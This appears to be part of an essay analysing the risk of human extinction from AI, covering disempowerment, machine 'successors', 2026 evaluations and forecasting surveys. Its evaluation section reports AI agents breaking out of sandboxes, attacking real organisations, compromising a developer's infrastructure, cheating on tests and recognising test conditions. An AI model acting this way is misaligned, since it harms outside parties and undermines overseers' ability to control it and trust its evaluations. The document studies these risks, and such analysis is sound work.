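The main evidence that lost economic importance leads to lost influence comes from *rentier states*, countries whose governments live on income such as oil money and need little from their citizens. *Position* names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich countries. But their wealth makes them better examples of relative disempowerment, since many of their citizens live comfortably and still have little say in how they are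 governed. Norway, by contrast, was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Today's democracies would enter the age of AI in Norway's position. But Norway still needs its workers and taxes them heavily, so it doesn't show what happens when a state needs neither work nor taxes from its citizens.

Individuals can also lose influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that following a chatbot's advice is harmless unless it leaves people with false beliefs, or leads them to make judgements or take actions that do not reflect their own values. The study treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and more deeply rooted in society's institutions than these individual losses.

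Lost skills, automated police and dependence on AI for food and power could plausibly keep people from ever taking back the decisions they had delegated, but there is no direct evidence yet that displacement would be permanent.

Kulveit and colleagues say only that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction". This could happen, for example, if people could no longer afford what they need to live. Markets have had a similar effect before. Smith mentions a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century, which the growing of crops for distant buyers is thought to have made worse. The victims could not vote out their colonial government. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, which again suggests that political rights would matter more than wages. Most of India's population survived the famine,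 so it is much better evidence for the risk of mass death than for the risk of extinction.

People might also have too few children. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in many countries, but the decline began long before AI, and nobody knows whether artificial companions would speed it up. The population would in any case shrink slowly. If women everywhere had 1.5 children on average instead of the 2.1 needed to keep numbers steady, each generation would be about 71% as large as the last. At that rate, a population of 8 billion would take 27 generations, or about 800 years, to fall below a million. People would have centuries to change course, provided they still controlled enough land and resources to raise larger families.

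### Would replacement by successors count as extinction?

Some people would not regard the end of humanity as a disaster if machines carried on in its place. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines our "mind children" in his 1988 book of that name. He expected them to work for people for a while and then, like grown children leaving an ageing parent, go their own way while humanity faded. He also thought people might join them by copying their minds into machines.

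In a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that machines will succeed humans and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. Hendrycks quotes others with similar views. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Google's co-founder Larry Page regarded digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber said it was "okay" that humans would not remain the crown of creation, because they were part of a grander movement towards complexity.

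In *Human Extinction* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which our species disappears for good, from "final extinction", in which it also leaves no successors. If machines outlived the last human being, the extinction would be terminal but not final. Copied minds and heavily altered descendants are harder to classify, because people disagree about whether they would be human.

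An asteroid that killed everybody would leave no successor, so nobody could argue that humanity had been replaced by something worthy. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of extinction from each cause and still disagree about which was worse. Somebody who shared Moravec's hopes would rather lose humanity to thinking machines than to an impact, while somebody who cared only about human beings would see no difference.

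An obvious objection to welcoming successors is the lack of consent. A few researchers and companies would be making an irreversible choice for 8 billion people, most of whom have not been asked and would presumably refuse. Parents usually make way for their children at the end of a full life, which is different from being pushed aside in the middle of one or being denied the chance to have human children at all. Consent would matter less if the change took many generations and harmed nobody, but people would still need a real chance to say no.

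Others object that humanity is valuable in itself. People who love a language want it to survive, and would still feel the loss if a richer one replaced it. They may feel the same about human families, bodies, jokes and music. Someone like Sutton could call this mere loyalty to one's own kind, but people can want humanity to continue without thinking that humans are better than every possible being, just as parents need not believe that their child is the best in the world.

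It remains unclear whether the machines would experience anything. If they did not, they could fill the galaxy with science and industry with nobody to enjoy them, a world Nick Bostrom compared to a Disneyland without children. Clever behaviour would not prove that a machine has experiences, since one trained on human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any. Experience alone would not make the future good either. Hendrycks argues that evolution produces arms races and suffering as readily as progress, and that machines shaped by the same competition could end up in endless conflict.

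These doubts are a reason to delay, even for people who want machines to inherit the universe. Hendrycks estimates that each year of waiting would reduce the number of galaxies colonised by a few at most. If they hurried and left the universe to machines that felt nothing, or that only suffered, there might be nobody left to correct the mistake.

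## What tests and incidents show about present AI systems

Some premises of the takeover argument already apply, in a weaker form, to existing AI systems. If the argument is broadly right, AI should be gaining abilities that would help it take power, speeding up AI research, and sometimes doing things that neither its makers nor its users wanted. In 2026, researchers found evidence of each.

### Hacking and biology

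An AI system that could hack other computers could use them to run copies of itself or steal money, and Carlsmith counted hacking among the abilities that bring real power. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures this ability with simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended simulated network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

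By December two OpenAI models could reliably break into Zero Energy, a much harder network than The Last Ones. It has stronger security controls, and nobody deliberately planted a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The models started with one computer connected to the network and no passwords. AISI told them to take administrative control of the research division's Windows machines, but didn't tell them how.

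| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that it would always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 83% would have about a 1 in 10 chance of the same result.

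Zero Energy was also easier to attack than a well-defended real network. It had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal servers without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. But AISI thinks a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the models' results.

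AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally limit such use, which makes the test a poor measure of what a criminal could do with the public version. This matters less for the takeover argument, because safeguards against misuse by customers might not restrain a model that attacked on its own initiative from inside its developer's network. The absence of defenders is a bigger limitation, since alert staff could cut off either kind of attacker.

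Tests on real software and hardware gave less dramatic results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, Astra had a success rate of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level. One way a model can reach that level is by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

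Biology is probably more important than hacking for extinction risk, since RAND could not rule out AI killing everyone with designed pathogens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

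Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did somewhat better in an exercise quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Judgement matters most here because a pathogen that could kill nearly everyone would almost certainly have to be new.

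### AI research by AI

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change point out that AI companies use their own models to build the next ones. The companies now publish figures on how much this helps.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the research tasks that staff give them. In October, agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate.

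Agents are also much better at some kinds of research work than others. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Researchers interviewed by OpenAI still criticised the agents' judgement. The researchers credited humans with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

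It is hard to get from completion rates to the speed of research. A simple formula gives a rough limit:

**greatest speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work that agents take over)**

If agents took over 46% of all research work and did it instantly, people would still need 54% of the original time for the rest, and research would go 1.85 times as fast. The real gain from these tasks must be smaller, because the 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and people have to check the results. For research to go ten times as fast, agents would have to take over 90% of the work. This calculation leaves out useful experiments that people would not have had time to run without agents.

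METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the speed-up directly at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. Over eleven weeks between August and October, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

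METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, compared with 1.9 times from all causes combined. But this was not a controlled experiment, and outsiders cannot check most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

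Anthropic looks for whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said it had not seen one. METR's central figures are consistent with this, but at the top of its confidence interval AI alone would have made progress about 2.4 times as fast. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing its threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

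This is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research while people still direct it. The speedup isn't yet the "explosion" that Good imagined in 1959, and METR (2026) thinks Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. But the next step could be hard to predict. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

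### Actions nobody asked for

Evaluators test a model's conduct by putting it in a situation where it could do something forbidden and counting how often it does. Anthropic did this by deliberately leaving weaknesses in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Claude Mythos 5, tested in June, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports rates of 3.3% for Opus 5.5 in September and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 in November.

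On 28 July AISI found that some agents had gone outside their test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Evaluators had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, giving them access to the open internet and switching off some safety filters. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

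AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. The incident is better evidence than a staged test because the targets were real. But it happened during a hacking exercise, so it doesn't show that a model would attack people during ordinary work such as bookkeeping. The 8% failure rate (10 of 122 runs) doesn't describe any one model, because the runs were spread over several.

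If the agents attacked outsiders to help them solve the challenge, this was a mild case of instrumental convergence, much like the hacking by Carlsmith's imaginary power-grid AI. But the incident is evidence only of breaking rules to finish an assigned task, which is very different from trying to gain lasting power over people.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its incident as one of several across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents compromised the company's research infrastructure in July.

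Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5 gave little warning of the incidents that companies and evaluators later disclosed. In June Anthropic described the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. After the disclosures, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

The fall from 39% to 3.1% shows that newer models need not behave worse, but the trend differs between companies. AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI had also found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Developers can evidently reduce particular kinds of misconduct, but nobody has shown that they can do this reliably for each new model.

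Misconduct seems to be rare in ordinary use. Anthropic found it in fewer than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored around the time of Mythos 5.1. That rate is reassuring for someone using the model once, but a company running it constantly could still see many cases. At a rate of 0.01%, a billion responses would include 100,000 cases, though most would presumably be minor.

### Could present systems escape human control?

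The judgement mentioned earlier, that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The report appeared in February, before any of the hacking results and incidents described here.

Two of the gaps it listed, in long-term planning and in access to real-world systems, have since narrowed. GPT-6.2 Astra worked towards a single goal for 15 hours in a typical run on Zero Energy, and the agents in AISI's incident reached real systems on the internet. Models are also becoming harder to oversee. But AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, so the incident was far from a case of a machine that people cannot switch off.

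The review's conclusion therefore probably still holds, with a smaller margin than in February. Newer, narrower assessments have reached similar conclusions. METR and Anthropic both judged the catastrophic risk from automated research by Anthropic's July models to be low, and Anthropic has kept its misalignment rating at "low" for its later models. Neither gave a probability, and "low" might mean 1 in 100 to one person and 1 in 100,000 to another.

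### Tests of models and surveys of asteroids

AI evaluators observe how a model behaves in an invented situation and have to infer from that how it, or a later and more capable model, would behave in a real one. Astronomers tracking an asteroid, by contrast, observe the hazard itself, and its orbit is the same whether or not they are watching.

Test results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave in the real world if the model recognises the test. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

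An extreme example shows how much this could matter. Suppose Mythos 5.2 behaved exactly as badly as Mythos 5 whenever it took a scenario to be real, and perfectly whenever it recognised a test. If it recognised 92% of the tests, it would misbehave in 39% of the remaining 8%, or 3.1% of all tests, which is the rate Anthropic measured.

Opus 5.5 scored almost the same as Mythos 5.2 even though it said less often that it suspected a test, so better training is probably responsible for much of the improvement. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the score alone cannot show whether the improvement came from training or from recognising tests.

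Tests can also miss rare failures. Running 10,000 realistic scenarios without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 4,300, by the 10% standard used earlier for natural extinction. Widely used models face far more than 10,000 situations, and a takeover would have to succeed only once. More tests would lower that limit if they resembled the situations that mattered, but nobody knows what a real opportunity to take control would look like.

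Test results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in five months, and each new version needed its own tests. Even perfect results for every current model would set no firm limit on the risk from a more capable one. Asteroid findings last longer because orbits stay predictable for decades, so each asteroid that astronomers rule out permanently lowers the estimated risk for this century by a little.

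No test of a present system measures the chance of extinction. Estimating it from a 3.1% rate of sandbox violations would also require knowing how often such violations would lead to an attempt to take control, how often the attempt would succeed, and whether anyone would survive. The sandbox test measures none of these, nor whether machines could meet RAND's requirement that they keep running without human maintainers. Asteroid surveys also can't establish whether people could survive the failed harvests after a large impact, but they give astronomers a measured probability of the impact itself. The probability of an AI takeover still depends on judgement about machines that do not exist.

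## What forecasters and AI researchers say when asked for probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American group that studies how well people predict events, has run the largest forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, it asked 169 people how likely humanity was to die out by 2100 and what might cause it.

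### The 2022 tournament

Eighty-nine of the participants were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions about near-term events. They earned the label in a 2015 study or in later contests run by the company Good Judgment. The other 80 were experts. Williams writes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that FRI found them through advertisements and by contacting university departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk.

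Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, compared forecasts, tried to persuade one another and wrote up the best arguments for high and low figures. FRI gave prizes for good explanations. It could not reward accuracy about 2100, and nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction, so for the long-range questions it rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts, a method called *reciprocal scoring*.

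The table gives each group's median, the middle answer when the answers are put in order. The experts in each row specialize in that row's threat, except in the last row. FRI counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
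| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0043% | – |
| All causes | 1% | 6% |

The estimates for each cause do not add up to the total because FRI asked about the total separately. Both groups ranked AI first, at roughly five times the risk from nuclear war, although the experts' figures for both threats were seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters'. The two groups disagreed more about engineered pathogens, which superforecasters thought much less dangerous than nuclear war and experts thought more dangerous. The experts' figure for pathogens comes from only seven people. FRI also kept the pathogen questions out of the team debates, in case participants produced ideas that somebody could misuse.

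The superforecasters thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction but less likely to cause a catastrophe, which FRI defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports that the superforecasters' median estimates were 4% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 2.13% for an AI catastrophe. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe is crude, but it suggests that they expected about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with about 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. They ranked AI higher for extinction because they thought fewer people would survive an AI catastrophe. Nobody has been able to measure the chance that either kind of catastrophe would end in extinction.

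Their nuclear figure is also surprisingly high, at 1 in 1,350 over 78 years. The most pessimistic estimate based on Grilo's calculation was slightly lower, at 1 in 1,800 a century.

### Four months of argument

The experts and superforecasters in the exercise did not agree, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much in four months. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce good estimates that both groups could agree on.

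The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. One suggested explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will soon prove them wrong. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

Slow communication between teammates may be another explanation. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for a reply from teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames. By then the participant had forgotten the details. Others wanted live conversations.

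The Forecasting Research Institute later tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute asked them to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. This is a sensible way to test such a dispute, but the 2022 tournament had already shown how hard it would be. The people most and least worried about AI had agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. If two people expect much the same events until 2030, those events will do little to show which of them is right about 2100.

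### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025 FRI could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
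| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, superforecasters more so than experts. If the four events were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

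Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple prediction that nothing would change, or one that current trends would continue. FRI also found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so we can't use the results to decide whose long-term views to trust.

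Forecasters have generally continued to underestimate AI progress since the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts were close for most of the tests it asked about, though people underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 percentage points.

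FRI asked the superforecasters to assume faster progress, and their answers are a better basis for adjusting their extinction estimate than the size of their error about test scores. Among those who answered a later survey, the median risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. It rose to 1% for extinction from any cause if, by 2070, cheap AI could fully replace human labour or had transformed the world as profoundly. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. So somebody who now considers such AI almost certain, and otherwise trusts the superforecasters, should put the risk nearer 1% than 0.38%. The remaining sixfold gap between the groups must come from other disagreements, such as whether machines would turn against people and whether anyone would survive.

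The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round that asked them how likely AI was to directly kill more than 10% of humanity. The experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In 2022, the tournament's AI experts had said 0.35% and 5%.

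The figures did not rise despite four years of unexpectedly fast progress, although the estimates of risk before 2030 now cover about half as many years. The panel's members are different from the tournament's, so it is possible that nobody changed their mind. The tournament may have attracted unusually worried experts.

### Ord's table

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are probably the most quoted. Aird (2020) collected them in a database with many others, including those from a survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe by 2120, whereas the conference participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100.

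| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe | Conference: extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.01% | – |
| Asteroids and comets | 0.0001% | – |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | – | 5% |
| All causes | 17% | 19% |

Ord's figure for asteroids is lower than the 1 in 120,000 quoted earlier because the earlier figure was the chance of a large impact, and humanity would probably recover from most of those. He asked readers to treat his numbers as accurate only to an order of magnitude. In a 2024 talk on what had changed since the book, he said climate change had become less worrying and nuclear war more so.

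Ord and the tournament's participants both rank AI first, but Ord puts its risk at a hundred times that of nuclear war, compared with about five times in both tournament groups. Part of the difference could come from his wider definition, which includes cases where AI takes control permanently but leaves people alive.

In the 2008 column, weapons made with nanotechnology tied with AI at 5%, yet few people now put them near the top of the list. Nobody has built such weapons or proved them impossible. Experts mostly turned their attention elsewhere, and they could do so again, which is a reason to be cautious about expert opinion.

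Aird also notes that the estimates in the database are not very independent, because many of the people who made them knew one another and had seen one another's numbers. Twenty similar estimates from people who have read the same few books might be little better evidence than one. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the loss to humanity's future from failing to align AI at about 10%, but called this "kind of a random number" and said he would give different figures if asked again.

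### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can reach more people than a tournament, but respondents usually spend a few minutes on the question rather than months. In a survey published in 2017, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that machines able to do everything people can would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was again 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers, which barely affect the median. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* quoted the mean when complaining that the 2022 tournament was out of date. Both figures include disempowerment, so neither is the chance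 of extinction alone.

A newer survey, by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, produced much higher estimates. Its 272 experts estimated the chance that each of several AI risks would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. According to a chart published by Scribner, they gave dangerous AI capabilities the highest chance, at 21.5%, followed by cyberattacks and weapons at 21%, with false information last at 12.8%.

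These experts evidently had in mind something less severe than human extinction, or even the death of a tenth of humanity, which FRI's panel put at 0.3% by 2030. It is hard to see how false information could have a 1 in 8 chance of killing 800 million people in five years. The 70-fold gap between 21.5% and 0.3% is probably due more to how the experts understood "catastrophic" than to how worried the two groups are.

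### Individual estimates

The public debate of 2026 has been mostly about individuals' estimates. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is among the most alarming because it refers to literal extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton gave CNN a figure of 10% to 20% in August, but added that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

The table sets these beside the group estimates.

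| Source | Estimate | Outcome | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction | 2100 |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | 3% | Extinction | 2100 |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | Extinction | About 2036 |
| FRI's expert panel, 2026 | 2% | More than 10% of people killed | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 5% (median) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date |
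| Toby Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe | 2120 |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | "Catastrophic outcome" | No date |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2026 | 10% to 20% | "Doom", undefined | No date |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", undefined | No date |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", undefined | No date |

Only the first three rows are estimates of extinction. Even specialists confuse these with estimates of other outcomes. FRI's announcement of its 2026 forecasting project describes Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction, but Scribner reports it as the chance of a catastrophic outcome.

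Yann LeCun gives no number but considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a "nuclear Holocaust". How far this conflicts with the estimates in the table depends on whether he means mass deaths or extinction. The superforecasters also thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, though only twice as likely, but they considered AI the greater extinction risk.

### No track record for unprecedented events

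Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting events up to about two years ahead, mostly in politics and economics. A forecaster who gives a 10% probability to each of a hundred such events is well calibrated if about ten of them happen. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, because extinction can happen only once and no one would be alive afterward to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

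Surviving the century would teach people very little either. Suppose someone thinks that the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are equally likely to be the right figure. The chance of surviving AI until 2100 is 99.62% on the first view and 97% on the second. If humanity does survive, the probability that the superforecasters were right rises only to

**0.9962 ÷ (0.9962 + 0.97) = 50.7%**

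Nearly eighty years of waiting would leave the dispute almost unchanged. Humanity's survival is better evidence against an estimate like Yampolskiy's, but only once the dangerous machines exist.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' forecasts, was meant to fill this gap. Hadshar cites evidence that people who do this well are also better at short-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether that holds for long-range questions. The top-scoring fifth of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole, but that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small community and have often discussed such questions, so their scores might reflect familiarity with one another's views rather than foresight.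 A group could also score well even if its members all made the same mistake.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and FRI has started publishing their estimates of catastrophic risks. This makes forecasts much cheaper and more frequent, but it doesn't show that they are reliable about extinction, which is very unlike an ordinary question. As Alexander says, researchers still have to learn how much the AI forecasters' accuracy declines on other kinds of question.

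### Who answers, and how the question is put

People who think extinction is likely have more reason to study it and answer surveys about it. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Worried experts might be more willing to spend months on the subject, but nobody has shown that this raised the experts' median estimate.

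Selection can also lower a survey's estimates. Researchers who think the risk is very high may refuse to work on advanced AI, which would exclude them from a survey of people who publish on it. Surveying only people who have never thought about extinction would avoid some of the selection bias, but their answers would hardly be more reliable.

The wording of the question can affect the answer more than who is asked. When FRI asked 912 American college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, FRI gave people from the same sample some examples of likely and unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in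 30 million.

Part of this is probably *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. People also rarely write a percentage with six zeros after the decimal point, and mentioning lightning strikes brings very small chances to mind. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be weaker among experts with settled views and superforecasters used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tiny fraction of the effect would exceed the eightfold gap between the two groups.

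AI researchers' answers depend on how the question is worded. In the AI Impacts survey, some people answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by *humans' inability to control* advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the figure for such outcomes from AI of any kind. The two figures can't both be right, because the narrower risk is part of the broader one.

The group's estimate also depends on how the answers are combined. In 2019, Metaculus users gave a median probability of 1% and a mean of 8% that no humans would be alive in 2100. In the tournament, the choice of average could change the figure for extinction from AI about 22-fold, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*. The median is a reasonable choice if extreme answers seem careless, but it gives no extra weight to a few people who have seen a danger that the rest have missed.

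### Choosing the past cases

Good forecasters usually start with how often an outcome occurred in similar past cases, then adjust for what is different about the new one. Machines more capable than people have no obvious precedent, so Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried several groups of past cases for comparison. The table shows the average estimate from four of these groups for the risk of extinction over fifty years, with more weight on the comparisons that seemed more relevant.

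| Past cases | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Other suspected threats to humanity, such as asteroids, supernovae and bioterrorism | 0.005% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Species that met a much more intelligent one | 6.7% |

The last figure is more than 1,200 times the first. AI looks more dangerous the more it resembles the arrival of humans among other animals rather than an asteroid.

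The animal comparison is the closest to the takeover argument because it involves one kind of agent outsmarting another. Freitas-Groff counted, among other cases, the large animals that died out soon after people reached their continents. Estimates within this class ranged from zero to 67%, depending on which animals are included and how much one adjusts for humans being more adaptable. Unlike mammoths, people are building their potential rival and can study it first, but they are also helping to make it more capable.

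The figure for inventions depends on a count and a starting assumption. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the observed frequency is zero. To avoid concluding that the risk is zero, Freitas-Groff used a standard starting assumption that adds half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival to the record. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, this gives

**estimated chance = 0.5 ÷ (n + 1)**

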